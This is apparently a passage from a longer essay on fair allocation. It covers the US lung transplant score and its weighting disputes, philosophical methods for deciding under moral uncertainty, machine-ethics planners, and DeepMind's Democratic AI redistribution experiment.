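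Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel examined eight simple principles for allocating scarce medical treatment in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009), and found each insufficient alone. A lottery ignores differences that matter, such as whether treatment would work. First come, first served favours people with money and connections. Treating the sickest first ignores how much they would benefit. Treating the youngest first ignores prognosis and would put a baby ahead of a teenager. Saving the most lives doesn't help choose between two patients who each need one organ. Maximising years of life ignores who gets those years. Rewarding past service and favouring people whose work will save others are relevant only in some situations.

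The "complete lives system", a proposal for allocating scarce medical treatment, combines several of these principles. It gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40, factors in prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries to choose between similar patients. In a public health emergency, it can also favour essential workers.

A score that combines several principles can have the faults of each one. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel accept this, and leave out sickest-first and first-come-first-served because they consider both flawed. But they don't supply a formula, so someone who agrees with them still has to decide how many extra years of life expectancy should outweigh a ten-year difference in age.

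### The American lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) has used a formula of this kind for lungs since March 2023. When a donor's lungs become available, software scores every medically eligible patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score is a weighted sum of eight ratings:

score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₈R₈.

Each rating R runs from 0 to 1, and the weights W add up to 100, apart from rounding. The table gives the current version from the guide by HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network, and adds the principle each attribute most plausibly serves.

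| Attribute | Weight | Rating | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.6111 | (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24, where d is the predicted number of days alive in the next year without a transplant | Priority to the worst off |
| Survival | 23.6111 | s / 1,826, where s is the predicted number of days alive in the five years after a transplant | Greatest total benefit |
| Blood type | 4.7222 | O: 1; B: 0.448; A: 0.061; AB: 0 | Equal opportunity |
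| Antibodies | 4.7222 | (100^p − 1) / 99, where p is the share of donors the patient's antibodies rule out | Equal opportunity |
| Height | 4.7222 | The same formula, where p is the share of donors of unsuitable height | Equal opportunity |
| Youth | 18.8889 | 1 for patients under 18 when they joined the list, otherwise 0 | Priority to people who have had the least life |
| Past living donation | 4.7222 | 1 for past donors of any organ, otherwise 0 | Desert, based on sacrifice |
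| Distance | 15.0000 | 1 at the donor's hospital, 0.88 at 100 nautical miles, 0.85 at 400, 0.25 at 1,000 and 0 at 5,181 | Efficiency |

The urgency curve is steep for patients close to death because, as Miller and Alcorn explain, losing one day matters more to someone who can wait four days than to someone who can wait 100. The survival curve is a straight line because the OPTN's lung committee, which designed the score, valued every day of life after a transplant equally.

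Children under 12 get fixed points for urgency and survival because the prediction models are less reliable for them. The survival model is also weak for older patients. Its five-year C-statistic is 59.3 percent, so it correctly ranks pairs of patients by survival about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some commenters on the original proposal therefore wanted survival to count for less than urgency, but the committee kept the weights equal.

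### Exchange rates

A weighted sum fixes how much of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. Each predicted day of life after a transplant adds 23.6111 / 1,826, or about 0.0129 points. Having donated an organ is worth the same as 365 days of predicted survival (4.7222 / 0.0129), and being under 18 is worth about 1,461 days.

Urgency counts for more, relative to survival after the operation, when a patient has less time left. For a patient expected to live ten days without a transplant, losing one of those days adds about 0.2 points, as much as 15 more days of predicted survival after the operation. For a patient expected to live 300 days, losing one adds only as much as 1.2 more days of predicted survival after the operation.

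An adult can rank above a teenager if the adult's case is urgent enough. If the two differ only in age and urgency, and the teenager is expected to survive the whole year, the adult ranks higher when expected to live less than about 24 days.

People can judge these comparisons more easily than the weights. Few have an opinion on whether past donation should be worth 4.7222 points, but many could say whether it should outweigh an extra year of someone else's life.

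### How the committee set the weights

The committee began with the analytic hierarchy process, a method developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as survival and four times as important as distance, and survival twice as important as distance. One way to calculate the weights is to multiply each attribute's three ratios, including its ratio of 1 to itself, and take the cube root:

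- urgency: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2
- survival: (½ × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 1
- distance: (¼ × ½ × 1)^(1/3) = ½

Dividing each result by their total of 3.5 gives weights of 57, 29 and 14 percent. The calculation also produces weights when the answers are inconsistent. If the same person had rated distance and urgency as equally important, no set of weights could match all three answers, but the calculation would still give 41, 33 and 26 percent.

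*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part in a 2020 exercise to rank priorities for allocating donor lungs. Of these, 44 percent worked at transplant hospitals and 31 percent were patients or people close to them. The average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise, and Alcorn warns against reading it as a survey of public opinion. Staff of organ recovery organisations ranked past donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

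The table compares the results, averaged equally over six groups of participants, with the weights implied by the old rules and with those in the score:

| | Implied by the old rules | Pairwise comparisons | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 5% (blood type only) | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
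| Youth | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past living donation | None | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The committee gave past donation less weight than the participants' answers suggested, because past donors rarely need lungs and a higher weight would have reduced the other weights. It gave urgency and survival more weight after simulations in which this combination produced the best overall survival, counting both the waiting list and the first two years after a transplant.

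Participants compared urgency with a patient's chance of surviving one year after a transplant, but the committee then applied its weight to five-year survival. Some participants had asked for a longer period, and a one-year measure would barely distinguish between recipients, since about 90 percent survive the first year. Still, someone who thinks one-year survival deserves a fifth of the points may not think the same of five-year survival.

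### After March 2023

In the simulations, the chosen weights reduced deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260. Giving urgency twice as much weight as survival reduced them further, to 231, but slightly more recipients then died within two years of their transplant.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first studies after the change, reports more transplants and lower mortality on the waiting list. These studies compare periods before and after the change, so they can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of other developments, such as the growing number of donors whose hearts have stopped.

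Patients with blood type O did worse at first under the 2023 score. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, about half of all donors, while patients of every other type can accept type O lungs too. The old rules had partly protected them by offering lungs first to nearby patients with the donor's blood type. The 2023 score removed that protection and gave them few points in return, because the committee wanted blood type, antibodies and height to follow the same steep curve. On the current antibody curve, a patient who can't accept lungs from half of all donors gets only 9 percent of the available points, which would be about 0.45 out of 5.

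Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, writes in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after the score took effect. A correction in September 2023 gave them the full 5 points, and their transplant rates improved. The American Society of Transplantation (2023) had supported the change. The problem did not go away entirely, since the lung committee was again discussing access for type O patients in October 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

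One reason the original scale failed may be that it measured only how many donors a patient can accept, not how many other patients compete for the same lungs. That competition puts type O patients at a particular disadvantage.

### The dispute over distance

In October 2025, HRSA reported that organisations were increasingly offering lungs out of sequence, skipping patients whom the score ranked higher. The rise coincided with the score's introduction. On 20 November, the OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15. It also replaced two distance scales with the current one, which falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. The new score took effect in May 2026.

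The board multiplied every other weight by 85/90, so the ratios among them stayed the same. A past donation is still worth 365 days of predicted survival, and two patients at the same hospital stay in the same order. But distance now counts for more relative to the other factors. A patient 1,000 miles from the donor gets 9 points fewer than one 400 miles away, and would need 696 more days of predicted survival to make up the difference.

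Suppose two adults, Dina and Emil, differ only in urgency, survival and distance. Dina is expected to live 60 days without a transplant and 1,200 days with one, and her hospital is 800 miles from the donor. Emil is expected to live 150 days without a transplant and 1,400 with one, and his hospital is 100 miles away. The table uses the current distance scale throughout, to isolate the effect of the weights:

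| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina, distance weight 10 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 35.2 |
| Emil, distance weight 10 | 5.9 | 19.2 | 8.8 | 33.9 |
| Dina, distance weight 15 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 35.8 |
| Emil, distance weight 15 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 13.2 | 36.9 |

Dina gets the first offer under the old weights and Emil gets it under the new ones.

The OPTN expects the change to shorten journeys, simplify the logistics and improve compliance, though it says this won't end out-of-sequence offers completely. The steeper scale should also put fewer different hospitals near the top of each list. There is also a fairness argument for the change, because patients gain nothing from a high rank if the people placing the lungs ignore it.

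Critics object to both the decision and how the board made it. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) says that the lung committee had voted unanimously against the change and that the public had no chance to comment beforehand. The foundation adds that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients who are hard to match. RT Magazine reports that a study by Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that patients with features such as blood type O lose more priority when distance counts for more. An anonymous transplant physician who commented on the proposal says public scrutiny had already brought out-of-sequence offers back down to their earlier level. If so, enforcing the existing ranking might have been enough.

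Two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, point out that hospitals can already filter out distant offers. They worry that the change will harm older patients with scarred lungs, who already get fewer points for predicted survival and may need lungs from farther away.

Sinha suggests taking the extra 5 points only from youth, which would fall from 20 to 15 while everything else returned to its earlier weight. Under those weights, the formula would rank an adult expected to live less than about 55 days above an otherwise identical teenager expected to survive the year, contrary to Sinha's claim that no adult, however ill, could overcome even a 15-point advantage. His proposal would therefore shift priority from children to very sick adults.

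Public comments closed on 3 July 2026, and the board was then to decide whether to make the change permanent. A month earlier, the network was still developing organ-specific data on out-of-sequence offers, which a board member had requested to help judge the change (OPTN, 2026).

### Hidden weights and unlimited trade-offs

The type O problem arose even though blood type had a weight of 5 from the start. The shape of a rating scale can matter as much as the published weight. Because the urgency scale is curved, a patient expected to live for half of the next year gets only a sixth of the urgency points, or 3.9. A straight-line scale would triple that to 11.8, a bigger increase than the patient would get if the weight on urgency were doubled.

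The range of a scale has a similar effect. The 81 percent figure for distance under the old rules comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that distance still mattered most over more realistic ranges, but its share was far below 81 percent. The weights alone don't show how much an attribute matters in practice, so a designer should also publish exchange rates at several points on each scale.

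A sum also allows a large advantage on some principles to cancel a disadvantage on any other. In HRSA's worked examples, a 16-year-old expected to live 347 days of the next year without a transplant scores 67.6 points, of which urgency contributes 0.17. A 69-year-old past donor expected to live 200 days scores 40.7, and would still score only 61.1 with just hours to live. This order may be defensible, because the 16-year-old's antibodies rule out nearly every donor and another match might never come. But the teenager would also rank first if the same points came from attributes that gave no such reason for priority.

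A designer could prevent this by adding a constraint that overrides the sum, such as offering lungs first to anyone expected to live less than a week. Such a constraint would bring back a hard boundary like the ones the score replaced, and it could direct lungs to patients who are too ill to benefit much, which Sinha thinks the present score already does. He would reduce a patient's priority once the expected benefit falls below some threshold.

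Another possibility is to multiply ratings instead of adding them, so that a very low rating on one attribute makes the whole score low. This might suit urgency and survival, but not blood type, because every patient with type AB has a rating of zero and would always come last.

For now, if the score ranks a patient inappropriately, the hospital can ask a review board to correct it. The board can grant extra points for urgency, but only up to the maximum for that attribute, so an urgency exception could not raise the 69-year-old's score above 61.1.

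## Deciding under uncertainty about which theory is right

A designer who combines urgency and survival in one score thinks that both matter. Another designer might believe that a single theory of justice is wholly right but not know which, a situation philosophers call moral uncertainty. This designer gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and then needs a method for turning the credences into a decision.

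Suppose the designer in the running case has a credence of 40 percent in the product rule, 40 percent in the relative-investment rule and 20 percent in the equal split. The simplest compromise is to average the three divisions, weighted by credence, which gives Ana 124.8 coins, Ben 129.6 and Chloe 105.6. A weighted sum of principles could give the same division, but on the grounds that contribution, sacrifice and equality all matter. If they do, the average may be exactly what justice requires. If only one of the three rules is right, the average is certainly wrong, because none of them produces it, but it avoids a larger mistake.

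### Following the most credible theory

Edward Gracely proposed in 1996 that people should follow the theory most likely to be right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this "My Favorite Theory" and reject it.

In the running example, two theories tie for first place, and Ana gets either 180 coins or 72. If the designer could pick either theory each time, the system might switch between them every month. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman prevent this by ruling out whichever of the tied theories the decision-maker violated most recently. A system that began with the product rule would then have to keep using it, so an arbitrary first choice would make a difference of 108 coins to Ana every month.

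A deeper problem is that the choice of rule can depend on how the designer counts theories. Luck egalitarians and desert theorists who reward sacrifice can both support the relative-investment rule, while libertarians and desert theorists who reward contribution can both support the product rule. If the designer lists the first two views separately with 20 percent each and the last two as one theory with 40 percent, the product rule wins. Combining the first two and splitting the last two makes the relative-investment rule win instead.

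Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as one only if the person deciding is certain never to face a case where the theories differ. Libertarianism and the contribution theory fail this test because they differ on what Ana deserves if she has agreed to an equal split. Under this test, a favourite theory can have very little credence. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone is 98 percent sure of prioritarianism but divides that credence equally among 98 versions, which give slightly different weights to the worse off. Utilitarianism gets the remaining 2 percent and becomes the favourite theory, so the person follows it even when all 98 versions recommend the same alternative.

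The designer could instead choose the option most likely to be right, judged by the total credence of the theories that permit it. This avoids the counting problem but ignores how serious each mistake would be. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters and that it doesn't. One of her options is right if it matters and extremely wrong if it doesn't, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. They think she should choose the third, even though she knows it is wrong.

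### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues propose a method that takes account of the size of mistakes. They call the strength of the reasons for an option, according to a theory, its choiceworthiness. If pᵢ is the credence in theory i and Cᵢ(x) is the choiceworthiness of option x according to that theory, the best option maximises

p₁C₁(x) + p₂C₂(x) + … + pₙCₙ(x).

Expected utility theory uses the same calculation for uncertainty about facts. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7, even though the digit is already fixed. The book argues that uncertainty about moral truths should be treated the same way. It adds that people may not know which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone who wonders whether a chicken is a person may be unsure what chickens experience or unsure what makes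 something a person, and it would be odd if whether they should eat chicken depended on which.

The method needs theories that measure how much better one option is than another, in units that someone can compare across theories. None of the rules in the running case provides such a measure. The designer has to add one, for example by treating a division as worse the further it is from the one a theory recommends. If rᵢⱼ is what theory i would give person j, one possibility is

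Cᵢ(x) = −[(x₁ − rᵢ₁)² + (x₂ − rᵢ₂)² + (x₃ − rᵢ₃)²].

Squaring the differences makes one large error count more than several small ones with the same total. The designer could instead use absolute differences, so that every misallocated coin counts the same.

| Measure of error | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 124.8 | 129.6 | 105.6 |
| Absolute differences | 120 | 120 | 120 |
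| Squared differences, with breaches of the product rule counting ten times as much | 168.0 | 122.1 | 69.9 |
| Absolute differences, with breaches of the product rule counting ten times as much | 180 | 120 | 60 |

With absolute differences and equal stakes, the system chooses the equal split, even though the designer has the least credence in that theory. It does so because the equal shares are in the middle of those the three theories recommend. Either raising or lowering Ana's share from 120 moves it away from the recommendations of theories with 60 percent of the credence, and the same is true of Chloe's share. For Ben, two of the three theories, with a combined credence of 60 percent, recommend exactly 120.

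A follower of Nozick may reject both measures because, in their view, taking even one coin from Ana without her consent violates her rights. If, under every theory, all departures from its own division were equally wrong, the product rule and the relative-investment rule would tie again.

### Comparing stakes across theories

The last two rows of the table show what happens if the designer thinks breaching the product rule is far more serious than breaching the others. A libertarian might say that breaching the product rule amounts to theft, whereas departing from an equal split only leaves some people with less than their fair share. The credences have not changed, but Ana gains 43.2 coins under the squared measure. The number ten does not come from any of the three theories, since each describes wrongs only in its own terms.

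*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) questions the analogy between moral uncertainty and uncertainty about facts. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but libertarians and egalitarians have no agreed unit of injustice. MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparing the size of an injustice across theories often makes sense, and that there is a principled way to put theories on one scale when it doesn't.

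One way is variance normalisation, which rescales the theories' values so that they vary equally across the available options. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) reports that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compared several ways of giving theories equal influence and found this the most promising. In the running case, the designer could divide each theory's squared errors by their standard deviation across the three recommended divisions. The equal split is closer to the other two divisions than they are to each other, so its errors vary less and its share of the total weight rises from 20 to 41 percent. The best division becomes 124.4, 126.9 and 108.7.

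The result depends on which options the designer lists. Suppose the list also includes giving all 360 coins to Ana, which is not the best option under any theory. This option scores far worse under the relative-investment rule and the equal split than under the product rule, so normalisation shrinks the differences between the other options more under those two rules. The best division is then 145.5, 125.5 and 89.0, which gives Ana 21 more coins than without the added option.

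### Fanaticism

Without normalisation, a theory with almost no credence can determine the decision if its stakes are high enough. Suppose the designer has 1 percent credence in the product rule, 66 percent in the relative-investment rule and 33 percent in the equal split, but counts breaches of the product rule a thousand times as much as breaches of the other two. Under the squared measure, Ana gets 171.7 coins, Ben 121.4 and Chloe 66.8, which is close to what the product rule alone would give them.

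If a system weights each theory's stakes by the designer's credence in it, a very unlikely theory can determine the decision when its stakes are high enough. This is called the problem of fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Absolute rights make the problem worse, because a right with infinite weight overrides every theory with finite stakes at any credence above zero.

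Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach either lets tiny probabilities of huge stakes dominate, is too timid about such stakes, or ranks options inconsistently when the set of options changes.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that someone facing moral uncertainty should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Newberry and Ord develop the idea. The delegates negotiate, and then each votes for one option. While negotiating, they believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Believing in the lottery gives even large delegations a reason to make concessions to small ones.

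In the running case, 40 delegates represent the product rule, 40 the relative-investment rule and 20 the equal split. If nobody compromised, the supposed lottery would pick one of the three divisions with chances of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Under the squared measure, a product-rule delegate would expect an error of 9,158 from this lottery, compared with 5,219 from the average division. The other delegates would also prefer the average division to the lottery. But all of them would also prefer an equal split to the lottery, so the incentive to compromise doesn't determine which compromise they reach.

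If the delegates simply voted on two divisions at a time, the equal split would beat each of the others by 60 votes to 40. With other preferences, there may be no option that beats all the others. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equally credible theories, in which two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, and they consider this a major defect. Voting on each decision separately can also produce a series of decisions that every theory rates below another available series. Negotiating all the decisions together would prevent this, but hardly anyone could work out the result.

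### Bargaining between theories

Bargaining theory offers a more exact way to choose a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for people who can all gain from an agreement. Adapted to theories with different credences, it chooses the option x that maximises

(C₁(x) − C₁(d))^p₁ × (C₂(x) − C₂(d))^p₂ × … × (Cₙ(x) − Cₙ(d))^pₙ,

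where d is the disagreement point, the result if the parties fail to agree. Only options that are at least as good as d according to every theory are eligible.

Suppose that disagreement in the running case leads to the 40-40-20 lottery. Under the squared measure, the Nash solution is then exactly the average division of 124.8, 129.6 and 105.6. Counting breaches of the product rule ten times as much doesn't change this solution, because the Nash solution maximizes a product and the extra weight only multiplies that product by a constant. The Nash solution therefore doesn't require comparing stakes across theories.

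But theories don't bargain, so no fact determines what would happen if they disagreed. The disagreement point could be a lottery, doing nothing, or a hypothetical result in which each theory gets the worst value it assigns to any available option. If the designer sets it using the worst of the three recommended divisions for each theory, the Nash solution is about 125, 128 and 107. The difference is small here, but a designer would have to check that for every new problem.

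Bargaining also ignores how much is at stake when there are only two options. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, considers someone who is 90 percent confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, but has 10 percent credence that it is seriously wrong. With a lottery as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution is to eat meat with 90 percent probability. A hospital with one kidney and two candidates would likewise draw lots weighted by its credences, even if the choice were trivial under one theory and grave under the other.

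When several decisions are considered together, a compromise between theories can follow each theory on the decision that matters most by its standards. In another of Greaves's examples, a person divides their credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality and faces two choices. They can kill one person or let two die, and they can donate to reducing extinction risks or to needy people nearby. The donation matters much more under utilitarianism, while the choice about killing matters much more under common-sense morality. The Nash solution is to let two die and donate to reducing extinction risks, which follows common-sense morality on the first choice and utilitarianism on the second.

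People who are unsure where to give often split their donations in proportion to their credences, and Kaczmarek and colleagues look for a theory that would justify this. For the 360 coins, this would mean dividing 144 by the product rule, 144 by the relative-investment rule and 72 equally, which again produces the average division. But proportional splitting doesn't cover indivisible goods, and it can be wasteful. In one of their cases, a donor is torn between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects cancel out. Funding malaria nets would be better than this on both views, so bargaining between them can lead to the nets.

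It is unclear whether bargaining is better than maximising expected choiceworthiness. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of that method. In their published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than a version that sets the stakes from the structure of each theory's values.

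### Moral uncertainty in machines

Few of these methods have reached working allocation systems. Recent computer science papers borrow parts of them, and not all use credences.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that evaluates sequences of actions under several moral theories. Stakeholders choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed. The planner removes every plan that another plan beats on at least one moral measure and matches on the rest. It then checks each possible outcome of the remaining plans for objections. There is an objection if, according to some theory, a different plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects from the start. A higher-ranked theory that favours the original plan can block the objection. For each plan, the planner multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by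 that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It picks the plan with the lowest total.

The test was a single dilemma with 286 combinations of state and time. Hal has lost his insulin and has a 60 percent chance of dying every ten minutes. He can wait for a delivery or take insulin from his neighbour Carla, who then has a 10 percent chance of dying every ten minutes. When the theories that protect Hal and Carla ranked equally, the planner chose to steal, with a total of 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the choice. When protecting Carla ranked first, the planner chose to have Hal wait at home. It took less than a tenth of a second, but Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory it uses to grow exponentially and recommend it only for small problems. Ranking theories also has the usual fault of a strict order,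 because if protecting Carla ranks first, even a tiny risk to her outweighs near-certain death for Hal.

*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) adapts a measure that banks use to estimate average losses in their worst cases. Each decision gets a moral score, a weighted sum of features meant to represent consequences, duty and virtue. During training, a neural network minimises its ordinary error plus a penalty for the morally worst cases. The user sets the weights by hand, for example at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, to reflect a preferred ethical outlook rather than credences in the different theories.

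The method was tested on 770 graduate applications and 32,582 loan applications. A setting, θ, controls how many of the worst cases the penalty covers.

| | Accuracy on admissions | Accuracy on loans |
|---|---|---|
| No moral penalty | 98.3% | 91.9% |
| θ = 0.05 | 97.4% | 91.0% |
| θ = 0.08 | 94.1% | 89.0% |
| θ = 1 | 58.2% | 79.5% |

The experiments show that a light penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, but they do not separately test whether the decisions became more just. The published formula for the penalty contains the moral scores but not the network's predictions, so it is unclear how the penalty changes what the network learns. The scores also have a view of justice built in. In the admissions data, five of the six moral features depend on grades or test results, so no choice of weights could represent the view of someone who objects to admitting people on that basis.

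Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, do use credences, and let them change with the situation. They argue that a robot with little time to calculate should put less trust in a theory that requires long predictions. Their main result concerns the weak Pareto principle: if every theory rates option b above option a, the overall ranking must put b above a. They prove that a method breaks this principle in some cases if it meets two conditions:

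- **Responsiveness.** Whenever one theory gives a a higher score than some other theory gives b, there is some set of credences that makes the method rank a above b. The credences can differ between the two options.
- **Unrestricted adjustment.** Starting from any credences, some context can change them into any other set, separately for each option.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition, and two simple ways of adjusting credences meet the second. The proof does not apply if the designer uses the same credences for every option. In that case, maximising expected choiceworthiness always satisfies weak Pareto, because an option that scores higher than another on every theory has a higher weighted average.

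The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiment. In one example, a firefighting robot can save either a store of insulin or a patient. Theory U scores these options 1 and 0, and theory V scores them 4 and 3. The robot starts with 60 percent credence in U and 40 percent in V. It uses these credences for the insulin, which scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the patient, V relies on a simple rule that needs no long calculation, so the credence in V rises to 87 percent and the patient scores about 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though both theories recommend saving the insulin.

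Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses in the combined data, and they don't consider it a fault. Such a reversal would be hard to defend in an allocation system. If every theory favoured giving Chloe a training place, she could reasonably object to losing it because the system gave the theories different credences for different applicants. The uncertainty in the robot example is about facts, such as whether more insulin will arrive. A designer could include that uncertainty in each theory's estimate of the outcome without changing the credences.

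### Whose credences

The averaging method is sensitive to the credences it uses. Moving 10 percentage points of credence from the relative-investment rule to the product rule gives Ana another 10.8 coins and takes 8.4 from Chloe and 2.4 from Ben. The designer therefore needs a reason to choose a credence of 40 percent instead of 50.

MacAskill and colleagues use the credences of whoever makes the decision, which in a public agency could be a programmer, a minister or a committee whose members disagree. Szabo and Modgil instead use the share of the population that supports each theory. These shares are easier to measure, but a theory's popularity is not its probability of being right. The shares may also reflect disagreement between people who are each certain of their own view, rather than uncertainty about which theory is right.

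### Uncertainty about the method

A designer may also be unsure whether to use squared errors, absolute errors or bargaining. Giving each method a credence doesn't resolve this, because the designer still needs a way to combine their results. If squared and absolute errors get equal credence, averaging their results gives 122.4, 124.8 and 112.8 coins, but averaging is itself one of the disputed methods. A designer who doubts it needs a further method, which can be doubted in turn.

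MacAskill and colleagues find this regress objection unconvincing. People who are uncertain about facts can raise the same doubts about expected utility theory, and they still have to decide. The designer has to stop somewhere, but can first calculate the result under several methods. In this example, the methods agree fairly closely if all theories have equal stakes, giving Ana between 120 and 125 coins. Letting the stakes differ changes the result far more than switching methods does.

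### Whether a public body may act on credences

Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect decisions at all. Elizabeth Harman argues that people who believe a wrong action is required don't care enough about what makes it wrong, so their uncertainty is no excuse. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody can reasonably expect more of a person who has examined the evidence and arguments as well as they can. An agency could use this defence if it had seriously considered the theories, but not if its contractor had simply entered three percentages.

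Even a careful agency has to justify its decisions to the people they affect. Ana could point out that the division it chose is wrong under every theory it takes seriously. The agency could reply, as Susan's case suggests, that knowingly making a small mistake can be better than risking a large one. But unlike Susan, who is choosing her own course of action, the agency is deciding what other people may claim. A court that is 60 percent sure a house belongs to Ana, for example, doesn't normally award her 60 percent of it.

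Following a single disputed theory would also need justification. The case for using credences is stronger before a rule exists. A legislature that is unsure which theory is right could debate the options, including the average division, and enact one of them. Officials would then apply a public rule without needing credences of their own. Ana could look up the rule and campaign to change it.

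## Letting the people affected choose the rule

An agency could let the people affected by its decisions choose the rule, instead of assigning credences to theories. Surveys of fairness views mostly ask people who have nothing at stake. Researchers have also had players vote on rules that set their own pay, trained models to vote on people's behalf, asked people to choose a rule before learning their own position, and collected principles from the public.

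### DeepMind's Democratic AI experiment

DeepMind trained an AI system to find a rule for sharing money that most players would vote for (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*). Groups of four people played an online game for ten rounds. In each round, the players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divided it among the players, who also kept whatever they had not contributed. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three all received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

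The AI's rule competed with three others. The strict egalitarian rule split the fund equally. The libertarian rule paid each player 1.6 times their contribution, which is both the product rule and the investment rule here, because everyone has the same multiplier. The liberal egalitarian rule was the relative-investment rule. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the three rules pay:

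| Rule | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

When people played under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time because players shared in the fund whether or not they had paid in. The libertarian rule encouraged contributions but left the starting inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the richest did not. The richest player in the example puts in 5 coins and gets back only 3.9, which may explain this.

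Testing thousands of possible rules on real people would have taken too long, so the researchers used games played by about 4,000 people to train neural networks to imitate how people contribute. These simulated players voted for whichever rule paid them more per coin of their endowment, because this measure had best predicted people's votes in pilot games. Training adjusted the AI's rule to win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the three rivals and mixtures of them.

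New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of its rivals, and voted on which to play again. The table shows the share of votes for the AI's rule:

| Coins per round for each of the other three players | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
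| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| All groups | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% |

(The counts behind the last column give 53.8 percent, slightly less than the published 54.5.) In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins, the AI's rule won 47.4 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

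The AI's rule also paid people according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore corrected for unequal starting wealth and penalised free riders. The rule favoured the poor partly because the simulated players voted as if an extra coin mattered five times as much to a player with 2 coins as to one with 10.

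The researchers also trained a rule on "rational" simulated players, who adjusted their contributions only to increase their own earnings. These players voted in the same way as the earlier ones and differed only in their contributions. The resulting rule paid most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the richest. When real people played, those in the richest position quickly stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Although the rule favored three of the four voters, it lost to the rule trained on imitations of real people, which won 57.2 percent of the vote. When all players started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

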